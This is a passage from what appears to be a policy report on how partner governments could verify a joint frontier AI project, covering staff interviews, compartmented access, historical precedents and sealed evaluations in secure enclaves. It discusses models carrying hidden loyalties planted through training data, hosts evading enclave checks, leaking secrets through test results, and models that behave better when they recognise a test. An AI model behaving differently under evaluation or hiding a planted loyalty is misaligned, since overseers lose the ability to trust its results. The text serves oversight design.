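Inspectors can learn some facts more easily from staff than from files. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors an explicit right to interview staff, and suggests that a researcher's own country could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. In a joint project, inspectors could ask several engineers separately who had approved a dataset or why a run had stopped early, and compare the answers with the logs.

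*Verifying International Agreements on AI* ranks interviews among the simpler methods of verification, but warns that their value depends on how well accomplices can lie. Interviews are more likely to expose a larger conspiracy. If each accomplice independently had an 80% chance of lying convincingly, two would both succeed 64% of the time, but five would all succeed only 33% of the time. Rehearsed accomplices would do better. The CIA and the NSA require polygraphs for all their personnel, but polygraphs offer little help because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

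*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also suggests that managers ask at least five employees from different divisions to sign regular statements that no forbidden work is going on. This makes it harder for a small group to hide a project from everyone else, and it gives inspectors specific people to start with.

Interviews are hard to manage because an engineer who honestly explains why a run was safe may also reveal the method. Agreeing on written questions in advance would reduce the leakage but give a guilty employee time to prepare. Inspectors could start with the agreed questions and ask others only when an answer did not match the records. Interviews will become less useful if AI systems take over most of the research, because there will be fewer people to ask.

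### Auditors and evaluators in 2026

AI companies already admit some outsiders, mostly on their own terms. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that access to non-public information usually depended on individual contracts that the public rarely saw. Developers could also strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Brundage and colleagues placed the best current practice at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, which they recommended as a baseline for all frontier developers. They recommended that the most advanced companies soon reach the second level, though even that would not protect partners against a deceptive host.

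Some of the methods in *Frontier AI Auditing* would suit a joint project at any level. A company can show its most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict secrecy agreement, or have an AI system summarise what it cannot show at all. Auditors should also state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding should lapse when those conditions change, because an old certificate would mean very little in a project that alters its models every week.

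Six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have voluntarily agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters (2026), *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check.

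Members of the US Congress have proposed a more intrusive arrangement in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as nuclear inspectors work inside power plants. It is not law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Such evaluators could learn far more than visiting auditors. But if the United States hosted the joint project, they would work for the government that the partners most wanted to check, so the partners would need to negotiate for their own people to work alongside them.

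Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). Under the AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts for an evaluation and request access to source code. It could use these powers on a model that the joint project sold in Europe, but they would be much weaker against one that stayed inside an American data centre. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Dutch engineer's right to enter that data centre would therefore have to come from the project's own treaty.

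## Compartmented access and who can see across it

Even with a right to enter the data centre, the Dutch engineer would not see everything in it, because the project would keep its secrets in separate compartments. To enter a compartment, a person must pass the vetting and be on that compartment's list of people who need its contents for their jobs.

Short access lists reduce the damage that spies can do. If a foreign service has a 1% chance each year of recruiting any given employee, it is almost certain to recruit someone who knows a training method that all 1,000 employees can read. If only 20 can read it, the annual chance falls to 18%.

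The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, took this approach very far. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official US history, staff divided up the plant blueprints so that no one person could work out much about the whole. They also split orders for raw materials among several suppliers and gave workers at one plant a plausible but false account of what they were making. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought people should know only what their jobs required. Under this rule, whoever defines a person's job also decides what that person may know. Groves applied it to members of Congress as well.

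Compartments can also slow the work. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that they had delayed the bomb by 18 months, because scientists in different compartments held facts that nobody put together. But Groves believed that they had made people more efficient by keeping them on task. In an AI project, compartments could also weaken safety testing, since testers who don't know how a model was trained may not know what to look for.

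### Five compartments

A joint project could begin with five compartments:

- weights: the model files and the keys that unlock them
- training methods: the code, the data and the records of each run
- test results: the questions, the model's answers and the testers' findings
- usage logs: who used the model, when and for what
- security design: floor plans, alarm settings and the results of practice attacks

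The overseers might have access on these terms:

| Compartment | Member governments | Auditors | Selected legislators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | None | Tests and brief training inside the enclave | None |
| Training methods | None | A small team, on site | None |
| Test results | Main findings | Everything | Summary |
| Usage logs | Totals, and their own records | Totals and a sample of conversations | Totals |
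| Security design | Overall judgement and overdue repairs | A separate team, on site | Overall judgement |

On its own, a member government could confirm only that the logs of its own use were accurate, and it would depend on the auditors for everything else. The auditors who tested the model could establish what it can do. The training-methods team could account for the declared runs and search for a hidden loyalty, and the security team could judge how well the project protects the weights. To confirm that the model in use is the one tested, someone would have to compare a fingerprint from the test compartment with one from the machines that run the model. Legislators could not confirm anything directly, but they would know what the auditors had concluded.

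### Misconduct in pieces

Suppose the head of the project wants the model to favour the host state in trade disputes. An engineer adds a few thousand examples to the training data under a dull label such as "diplomatic style", and the auditors who oversee the training data see no reason to open the file. A team in the test compartment notices that the model is slightly harsher on Japanese proposals than on American ones, but the difference could be chance. The usage logs show that an aide to the head of the project asked an unfinished version of the model about tariffs three nights in a row.

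Each of these facts has an innocent explanation, though together they would justify an investigation. Only a few people at the top are allowed into all three compartments, and one of them gave the order, so the auditors could all do their jobs well and still miss the pattern.

RAND's rule that no one may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once would make this worse. Thiergart and colleagues describe a similar weakness in AI chips, which cannot yet stop someone from combining several authorised operations to smuggle data out.

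### What Congress and the spies knew

Officials kept the Manhattan Project secret from most of Congress for years. The War Department first paid for it from general army funds, but by 1944 it needed more money than those could cover. In February and June of that year, officials briefed seven congressional leaders, out of 531 members. Congress then approved $800 million for the project under the heading "expediting production", as the journalist Catie Edmondson recounts in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. She found no sign in the record that anyone had questioned the item.

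*Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) described the growing impatience in Congress a year later. As Under Secretary of War, Patterson had to ask for more money for a project that employed 120,000 people and had already cost $1.2 billion. His department had refused to let a Senate committee under Harry Truman visit the plant in Washington state. Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman on the committee that approved army spending, now threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he himself did not know the nature of the project.

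Soviet intelligence was better informed, with spies at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists designed the bomb. The laboratory names four on its wartime staff: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the army machinist David Greenglass and the army technician Oscar Seborer, whose spying became public only in 2019. Counterintelligence officers did not discover the spying until after the war. Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, notes that the project's internal history, written in 1944, maintained that quick action had prevented any substantial loss.

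The Manhattan Project's security staff handled more than 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorised people and about 100 of suspected espionage (Aftergood, 2014, *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*). But compartments do little against a spy whose job gives them access to the secrets they want. Although briefing all 531 members of Congress would probably have caused more leaks, keeping them out did not stop the spies already inside the project.

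### Britain loses its partner

Britain's position was closer to that of a partner in a joint AI project. British scientists had led the early research on the atomic bomb, but Britain could not build the plants needed to make one in wartime. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Britain joined the American project, and neither country could use the bomb without the other's consent.

*Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memo by Arneson, sets out how the two countries agreed to share information. Members of a joint policy committee and their closest technical advisers could share everything. Scientists could exchange information with those working on the same part of the project. The committee had to approve each arrangement for sharing information on the design and operation of large plants. According to the National Counterintelligence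 Center, the British had found even before the agreement that the Americans used compartments as a convenient excuse for withholding information.

The partnership broke down soon after the war. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders promised "full and effective cooperation". When the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, asked for help with plutonium plants, President Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own atomic work during the war and was entitled to the information. The partners in MacAskill's proposal would give up frontier training, and might later have to make the same argument.

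In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which made passing on "restricted data" punishable by death (Brown, *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*). Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947 (International Churchill Society, 2013), so it passed the Act without knowing what an American president had promised. Minutes of the Combined Policy Committee, the joint body set up at Quebec, show that in February 1947 officials were still discussing what to do if they had to tell Congress (Combined Policy Committee, 1947). In January 1948 Under Secretary of State Lovett told legislators that the governments had dropped the consent clause, which he counted among the "embarrassing political provisions" of the wartime agreements (*Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, 1948).

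The Americans had some reason for caution. Fuchs, who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, was a Soviet spy. So was Donald Maclean, who handled atomic affairs at the British embassy from 1944 to 1948 and whose name appears at the end of the 1947 minutes. Maclean's case is more worrying for a joint project because he worked with the committee that could see across the compartments.

Britain tested its own bomb in 1952 but regained close nuclear cooperation with the United States only in 1958. A partner cut off from an AI project might not have years to catch up. The members should therefore put their rights to information in a treaty that each member's legislature has read and approved. The host's legislature could still repeal those rights, but it would be knowingly breaking a promise.

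### Paying for the F-35

Helping to pay for a project does not guarantee the right to inspect it either. Eight countries helped to finance the F-35, an American fighter aircraft that depends on about eight million lines of code. In November 2009 a Pentagon official said that none of these countries would receive the source code, according to The Aviationist's *F-35 JSF not an open source platform* (2009). A facility in the United States would supply upgrades instead.

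Britain had been so unhappy about access to the F-35's technology that some feared it would leave the programme. It reportedly reached an agreement with the United States in August 2006, and Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program* (2009) treated the 2009 announcement as a possible retreat from that agreement. By then the partners had been paying for the aircraft for years, so leaving was costly.

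Partners in an AI project would take a much greater risk than the F-35 partners did if they accepted upgrades in place of code. The F-35 partners could fly their own aircraft and measure how they performed, whereas a model with a secret loyalty might behave well for years and then favour the host in a crisis.

### A veto is not a view

Some safeguards let the partners stop something without showing them what is going on. For example, MacAskill's plan for Forethought divides the encrypted weights among the nine founders, six of whom must agree to unlock them. Any four could therefore stop the host from unlocking the weights at another site.

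The project has to unlock the weights inside the enclave to run the model or train it further. Once they are unlocked, holding part of the key does not let the partners see what the staff are doing. An engineer could copy the unlocked model, train the copy for another hour and save the result as a new file that the key does not protect. All nine governments would still have their parts of the key, but their veto would work only on the original file.

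The Quebec Agreement gave Britain this kind of veto over the use of the bomb, but no general right to know how the Americans were building it. Conversely, an inspector who can watch but not intervene may see a violation and be unable to stop it. The partners could combine a veto with inspection by releasing their parts of the key only for a stated purpose, after inspectors from outside the host state have checked the code that will run.

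### Briefing a few legislators

The seven congressional leaders briefed in 1944 learned the bomb's purpose, cost and likely power, but they could not independently check what they were told. One of them, Senator Elmer Thomas, had never heard of nuclear fission. Officials instructed another senator not to tell even his staff where he was going. The leaders were the people best placed to question the project, but they helped hide it by promising to prevent debate.

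Even this small group leaked. Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, later said he had caught one of the seven with a reporter who had apparently just heard the secret. Rayburn appealed to the reporter's patriotism, and the story never appeared.

Engel got further because he could object to the project's funding. He dropped his objection in return for a promised visit, and in May 1945 he and four colleagues spent two days at the uranium plants in Tennessee. Groves and another officer guided them around, and Groves chose what they saw. They returned convinced, perhaps rightly, that the government had spent the money well.

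If each of the nine legislatures in a joint project chose three members for secret briefings, 27 people would attend. At the same 1% annual risk per person, the chance that a foreign service recruited at least one of them would be 24% a year. They would receive summaries rather than training methods, so a leak would do limited damage. Each group should include an opposition member and a cleared technical adviser, and all nine should hear the same briefing so that the host can't give different countries different accounts.

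Legislators could also ask for spending figures. Patterson recommended showing Engel what the project had spent on land, housing and roads, which would have revealed little about the bomb to a spy. A breakdown of chips, electricity and staff by compartment could show legislators that one compartment had grown far beyond its stated purpose.

### An inspector general for every compartment

Someone whose job is to look across the compartments could deal with the central defect more directly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends an inspector general for a project run by the United States alone. Inspectors general work inside American government agencies and have legal powers to read records, demand information and investigate what whistleblowers tell them. The paper proposes a special office with its own AI experts, because existing offices are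 unlikely to have enough of them.

A joint project would have to decide who can appoint and dismiss the inspector general. If the host could do either alone, the partners would have the least reason to trust the office when it was investigating the host, which is when they would most need it. An inspector general with access to every compartment would also be a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service.

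Three inspectors general from different member states would be safer than one, although more people would know the secrets. Suppose the host has a 10% chance of pressuring or bribing each of them into silence, and a foreign service has a 1% chance of recruiting each. If these risks are independent, going from one inspector to three raises the chance of a spy in the office from 1% to about 3%, but cuts the chance that the host silences every inspector from 10% to 0.1%. The gain would be smaller if the host could pressure all three governments at once. Each inspector would need the right to report to the member states without the others' consent.

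### A board that can say no

Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a civilian board of technical experts whose decisions would bind the project. The technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, at four points: before training a large model, after the main training, before staff start using the model, and before it gains access to more systems. The project could continue only with the approval of a supermajority of the board. Board members would have the same access to buildings, information and staff as on-site contractors.

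These powers would go beyond those of the main American precedent, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board has up to five expert members, no more than three of whom may belong to the same political party. The US Department of Energy must give the board access to its nuclear weapons facilities and respond to the board's recommendations, but does not have to accept them.

A joint project could limit how many board members come from any one country, as the nuclear board does for political parties. If a board of nine had at most four members from the host state and needed six votes to approve a step, the host's members could never approve one without at least two others. The treaty would have to fix the allocation of seats, because the United States could otherwise use its majority of the votes to choose the whole board.

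A board that relied on the technical teams for its evidence could veto decisions but would have a poor understanding of the project. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore adds an internal audit team to examine how the project manages its risks, and a separate team to estimate those risks at each stage. The technical teams would report dangerous capabilities to both of these teams and to the board, so the project's managers could not easily suppress a bad result.

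The proposal limits the board as far as possible to technical safety and sets aside the danger that the project will concentrate power, which matters more in a joint project. A model that was technically safe but loyal to the host might pass the board's review. To prevent this, the members would have to give the board authority over loyalty as well and let its auditors look for evidence of it in the training data.

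### Partners in every compartment

The members could also agree that every compartment must include at least one person from outside the host state, so that the host could not keep any declared secret entirely among its own citizens. The partners should choose these people, since the host might otherwise pick foreigners who owe it their careers.

One outsider in each compartment would not be enough, because none could combine what they saw with what the others saw. Five compartments make ten possible pairs, and four people, each cleared for three compartments, can cover all ten:

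- weights, training methods and test results
- weights, usage logs and security design
- training methods, usage logs and security design
- test results, usage logs and security design

Every compartment would then have at least two outsiders. The trade scheme left traces in three compartments, so some of the four would still have to share what they had seen to catch it. The rules should therefore allow them to talk to one another in a secure room. The project would have to waive RAND's rule against belonging to two sensitive compartments, but only for these four people.

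As the host would point out, Fuchs was such an outsider, and he gave the Soviet Union a substantial part of what it learned about the bomb. But the other three known spies at Los Alamos were Americans, so excluding the British would not have kept the secret.

The rule also covers only compartments that the partners know about. A host willing to cheat could run a secret one alongside the official five. All members should therefore hold a register that lists every compartment, its purpose and its number of staff, and any work outside the register should count as a breach in itself.

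### Telling someone in another country

An employee may notice something wrong in a compartment that no honest overseer has thought to examine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but warns that their effectiveness depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Compartments reduce the number of people who might witness a violation. If five people see something suspicious and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 67%, compared with 20% if only one person sees it.

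Reporting misconduct to a manager is useless if the manager is involved, and officials of the host state may also be involved. The treaty should let any employee report to a cleared person from another member state with access to every compartment. An engineer could then report a single odd dataset without proving what it was for, and the recipient could check it against the test results and usage logs.

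National law could make it dangerous to report a treaty violation to another member. An American engineer who gave project secrets to a Dutch official might be committing a crime, even if the treaty allowed it, unless Congress had changed the law. Existing American whistleblower protections might not help much. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, they cover contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. A model's hidden bias toward American interests might not qualify. Each member would need to protect anyone who reported a reasonable belief that the project was breaking the treaty.

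The project could adapt the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for handling employees' technical disagreements. A panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, examines the disagreement and tries to settle it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting a representative speak for the employee, who could stay anonymous, because fear of retaliation has often kept people from using such channels. Anonymity would be hard to keep in a compartment of 20 people, where the details of a complaint may reveal who wrote it.

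A spy could use the complaint channel to send secrets abroad. To prevent that, the person who receives complaints should work inside the project's protected area, so that the details never leave it. If a complaint seemed serious, the recipient would send all member governments the same short notice at the same time, naming the rule at issue and asking for an inspection. Neither the project's managers nor the host government should be able to delay the notice.

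## Testing the model inside a secure enclave

Inspectors, auditors and complaint officers all have to learn some of the project's secrets, and any of them could leak what they learn. A secure enclave could reduce the number of people who need to know these secrets. It is a hardware-protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read. (A weight enclave is part of a data centre.) Companies that rent computers from a cloud provider use secure enclaves to hide their data from the provider. In a joint project, the host could put the model into a secure enclave, the auditors could enter their questions, and only the result would come out.

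The auditors' questions need this protection even if the developer is honest, because the questions can accidentally end up in the training data. *Double Blind Evals* cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing ways of testing secret models protect the evaluators' side particularly poorly.

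### A sealed test, step by step

Suppose the Dutch government wants to know whether the project's newest model would help someone make a biological weapon. Its auditors have 500 secret questions and a program that scores the answers. A procedure based on *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) would suit this test:

1. The project and the auditors agree on the software that will run and on what it may report.
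2. The project starts the software in a new secure enclave, which creates a fresh pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a file for the enclave, but only the private key, which stays inside, can decrypt it.
3. The chip signs a report that identifies the software and includes the public key. This signed report is an attestation.
4. The project and the auditors check the attestation separately. If it matches what they agreed, the project sends in the encrypted weights and the auditors send in the encrypted questions.
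5. The enclave decrypts both, takes a fingerprint of each and runs the test.
6. The enclave releases the agreed result, with a second attestation that ties it to the fingerprints of the weights, the questions and the scoring program. It then shuts down and erases its memory.

Attestation relies on a signing key that each chip derives from secret numbers the manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. As the machine starts, each layer of software takes a fingerprint of the next before handing over control. The chip then signs a report of these fingerprints, which covers everything from the start-up code to the test program. The auditors send a random number for the chip to include in the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

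The auditors cannot tell from a fingerprint what the program does, so *Double Blind Evals* recommends building the software from public source code in a way that always produces exactly the same file. Anyone can then rebuild it and compare fingerprints, and one honest person who gets a different result can expose a substitution.

Sometimes the code must be kept secret too, because the software that runs a model may reveal the model's design, and a scoring program may reveal what the auditors are looking for. *Double Blind Evals* describes a scheme in which each side can black out parts of its code before the other reviews it. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This protects the auditors' questions, but the project's hidden code could still change the model's answers, for example by replacing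 dangerous ones with refusals. The attestation should therefore cover the code that runs the model, and the project should have to use the same code outside the test.

Attestation would also let the governments holding the split key in MacAskill's plan know what software they were unlocking the weights for. Each government could keep its part of the key in a sealed device inside the data centre. The device would release that part only to an enclave running software that the government had approved.

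In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the machines that answer users also run the model in enclaves. Each enclave compares the fingerprint of the model's weights with the one in the published test result and stops if they differ. Every answer comes with a signed statement that the tested model produced it, and a Dutch official could check that statement. The host could still run a different model on machines outside the scheme, and only an account of all the project's chips would reveal that.

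The host runs the machine, so it could also switch the enclave off. It might stop a test it expected the model to fail and blame a fault. Or it might test many versions in private and publish only the best score. *Double Blind Evals* cites a finding that one leading developer did this with 27 versions of a model on a public leaderboard. Schnabl and colleagues propose publishing each attested result in a log that anyone can check. A joint project should also log the start of each test, so the partners could ask about any test without a result.

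The security rules for weight enclaves would also complicate testing, because the filters and reviewers that screen incoming data cannot read encrypted questions. The members could instead run an agreed filter inside the secure enclave. The filter would let the auditors' jailbreak attempts through and report only whether it had found malicious code.

### What the trials have shown

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for sharing data safely, tried out a sealed test with Anthropic and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the partners ran GPT-2, an openly available model from 2019, on five rows of a public biology dataset. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds,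 and the partners spent the rest of the time agreeing what to run. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial protected no real secrets.

Schnabl and colleagues used a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, with about eight billion learned numbers. Their enclave ran on ordinary processors without AI chips, so they had to store each number less precisely to make the model fit. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an unprotected AI chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Most of the extra cost came from the lack of an AI chip, since the enclave only roughly doubled the price of running the model on ordinary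 processors.

The compressed model also answered 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. The procedure can certify that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but the two may still behave differently. Overseers who want to know the worst a model can do should insist on testing the full version.

Newer hardware has removed most of the slowdown from running a model in an enclave. In 2026 the Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion learned numbers, on eight protected Nvidia H200 chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (2026) that protection slowed ordinary use by 6.7%, so a ten-hour test would take about 40 minutes longer. They write for Tinfoil, which supplied the platform.

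Pour Demain also attached tools that copy out the model's internal activity as it works. With these tools attached, the enclave slowed the model by 33.4%. The AI chips work at nearly full speed inside an enclave, but the machine has to encrypt everything that passes between them and the main processor. The main processor normally sends one instruction for each token, whereas the tools require hundreds. In another set of measurements, the tools more than tripled the running time even without the enclave, so the enclave caused less of the slowdown than the tools did.

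The first sealed tests to protect real secrets on both sides came later that year. Google DeepMind announced them in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, running on a single Nvidia H100 chip. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested it with unreleased questions on subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own secret questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

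*Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on these pilots, does not include scores or the number of questions. Its slowdown figure of less than 5% comes from Nvidia, not the pilots. The pilots therefore showed that a company and outside testers could agree on and complete the procedure, but not how much the testers learned.

The pilots also still required trust in Google. The testers could not inspect all the code that ran the model, because some of it was proprietary and replacing it would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build requires a private signing key. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave, much as the host of a joint project might.

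The largest models would need more machines. One terabyte of weights would fill at least 13 chips like the one in the Gemini pilots, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask and colleagues warn that a large cluster may leak information through the timing of messages between its chips, even if the messages are encrypted. Legal agreements and code review may still take longer than the computing; *Double Blind Evals* identifies them as the main bottleneck.

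### Who controls the hardware

These trials took place between cooperating parties. A dishonest host would look for ways around the protection, perhaps starting with the software. The security firm Trail of Bits audited an enclave system that Meta built so that WhatsApp's AI features could process messages without Meta reading them. According to the firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), developers must measure all critical data and never trust anything they have not measured. (TEE, or trusted execution environment, is another name for a secure enclave.) For example, a host could change what an approved program did by editing a settings file that the attestation did not cover.

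Physical attacks are harder to prevent. An enclave encrypts its memory, so someone who copied the memory should learn nothing useful. But in 2025 researchers published ways to attack commercial enclaves with physical access to the server. Manufacturers do not claim to protect against such attacks. Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips depend on the server's main processor, so an attacker who defeats the processor may defeat the AI chip too. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the AI chip protects itself without relying on the main processor.

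In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected simple forms of sealed testing to become available soon, but warned that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. A cloud customer can often assume that the provider's staff will not physically tamper with the server, but the partners in a joint project cannot safely assume this about a host with a superpower's intelligence agencies.

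The machine's location determines who gains from a physical attack. The host already has the weights, so breaking an enclave in its own data centre would give it the auditors' questions and perhaps the means to forge a result. If the machine were in The Hague, a spy with access to it could steal the weights. The partners would therefore probably have to accept a machine in the host state. They could choose it at random from the project's stock just before each test and keep it in a room that opens only to inspectors of different nationalities entering together. This would leave the host little time to tamper with it, but would not help if someone had altered the chips before delivery.

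The partners must also trust the chipmaker's root key, which the company uses to certify its chips. Anyone who controlled that key could certify a fake chip, and ordinary software could then sign a valid attestation for a test that never ran in an enclave. *Double Blind Evals* argues that users can trust an enclave if they think the cloud provider and the chipmaker are unlikely to collude. But the United States would host MacAskill's project, and the companies that supplied the protection in these trials (Intel, AMD, Nvidia and Amazon) are all American. The US government could order a company to cooperate and to keep the order secret.

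Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. This makes results harder to forge but secrets easier to steal. Suppose three types of enclave each have an independent 5% chance of being broken. An attacker would have to break all three to forge every result, and the chance of that is about 0.01%. Stealing the weights or the questions would require breaking only one. The chance that at least one can be broken is 14%, compared with 5% for a single enclave.

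The risks would not be independent if one government could give orders to all three companies. It might be better to add a small security chip from another member state to each test machine and require its signature as well. The partners would have to design this chip into the machines early. It would also need a reliable way to check what the main chips were doing, because otherwise it could end up signing a report that one of them had forged.

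### What a pass or fail gives away

Even if nobody breaks the enclave, information leaves it with every result. A bit is the amount of information in one answer to a question with two equally likely answers. More possible answers can carry more bits:

| What leaves the enclave | Possible answers | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of four grades | 4 | 2 bits |
| A score out of 500 | 501 | 9 bits |
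| A 500-word explanation | Practically unlimited | About 24,000 bits |

A pass-or-fail answer reveals at most one bit, but a dishonest auditor can run many tests. If a secret training setting has 1,024 possible values and each test shows which half of the remaining values contains it, ten tests are enough to find it, because 2^10 is 1,024. At about 47 bits per word of plain text, 2,800 answers could carry a 60-word description of a training method. Stealing a terabyte of weights this way would take 8 trillion answers, or about 250 years at 1,000 answers per second.

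The members should therefore limit how much information leaves the enclave. A limit of 1,000 bits a year would allow weekly pass-or-fail results on 19 dangers, which use 988 bits. The same 1,000 bits could carry only about 21 words of uncompressed text, or several times as many with compression. The limit should cover all overseers together. If each of the nine governments had its own 1,000 bits, a spy who obtained all their results could collect 9,000 bits.

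An honest auditor's pass-or-fail test may reveal much less than the maximum of one bit. If a model passes 99% of the time, each result carries only about 0.08 bits on average. Each result should still count as a full bit against the budget, since a dishonest auditor would design tests that the model was as likely to fail as to pass.

Auditors could still ask as many questions as they liked inside the enclave. They might give the model 10,000 dangerous requests and release only whether it had helped with more than ten, which would use one bit of the budget. The time a test takes can also reveal information, so the enclave should release its result at a time set in advance. Because an enclave erases its memory when it shuts down, the members would have to record the total number of bits released elsewhere. Otherwise, someone could restart the enclave and begin again with a full budget.

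A budget works best alongside limits on what the test program can read. A program that can read only the model's answers cannot copy the training code, no matter how many results it sends out. A program that can read the code and data needs a much tighter budget, and someone from another member state should check it for hidden instructions.

### When the model recognises the test

A secure enclave hides the questions from the project's staff, but the model has to read them. The model may recognise that they are a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Recent models often say they suspect they are being tested. This suspicion makes good behaviour harder to interpret, though it is not the same as cheating.

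Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of ordinary conversations but never in one it identified as a possible test. If it identified none of 500 test questions this way, they would almost certainly reveal the misbehavior. If it identified 95% of them, only about 25 questions could reveal the misbehavior, and there would be a 28% chance that the model behaved well in all of them. In that case, the attestation would be genuine, but the result would still mislead the Dutch government.

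More realistic questions would help. The best source might be the project's own usage logs, but these contain the members' confidential work. An enclave could replay conversations from the logs and score the model's new answers without showing either to the auditors. The members would need to agree on the scoring program, because nobody could read the conversations afterwards to check the scores.

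Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals because the model may suspect a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. When evaluators test whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended, as in tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, they can sometimes alter its internal activity. For example, they might suppress signs that the model suspects a test and see whether it behaves differently.

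With the right tools, evaluators could test the model inside an enclave. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that would give them measurements of the model's internal activity without the weights, and a controlled output channel to limit what they could take away. It describes the underlying enclaves as ready for use, but the interface still has to be built and tested. The same session could include the brief extra training that overseers need to uncover hidden abilities, as long as the enclave deleted the trained copy afterwards.

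### Questions nobody wrote in advance

A sealed test can answer only the questions written into its program. Investigators often do not know what they are looking for, as in the auditing game, where teams had to find an objective nobody had described to them. Investigators try something, notice an odd answer and think of a new test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their methods and change the scope of an audit as problems emerge. That freedom is hard to provide if both sides must approve every program before it runs.

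In OpenMined's 2024 trial, setting up and approving one very simple test took about 27 minutes, even with everyone on the call. At that rate, an investigation with 100 follow-up tests would need about 45 hours of joint meetings. Real secrets and more complicated code would probably add to that time. The host would also see the order of the auditors' test requests and could work out from it what they suspected.

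The members could speed this up by approving a set of tools in advance and letting auditors combine them freely inside the enclave. But investigators also need to read what the model wrote, and 50 pages of its answers contain more than a million bits. Under a limit of 1,000 bits a year, releasing them would take over a thousand years. Investigators who need this much detail have to read it on site, where vetting and escorts must guard against leaks as the enclave does in a sealed test.

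An AI investigator could stay inside the enclave, read everything and release only a short verdict. The enclave would then erase the investigator's memory, which nobody can do to a human inspector. But AI agents still miss many hidden behaviours, as the trial by Sheshadri and colleagues showed. The partners would also have to find an investigator that did not share the loyalty it was looking for.

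People on site can also notice things that are not in any file. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators who work inside a company could see how staff make decisions in practice and where those decisions depart from the written rules. For example, an evaluator might learn over lunch that a manager had stopped inviting the safety team to meetings, which no test of the weights would reveal. The paper also expects some developers to give evaluators deeper access if they work on site.

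A joint project could use sealed tests for recurring questions, such as whether each new version of the model will help with biological weapons. All nine governments could receive the results without anyone else learning the secrets. If the model fails a sealed test, or the host stops one without a good explanation, the treaty should automatically give inspectors the right to enter the relevant compartments and find out why.

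## Verifying records of training and use

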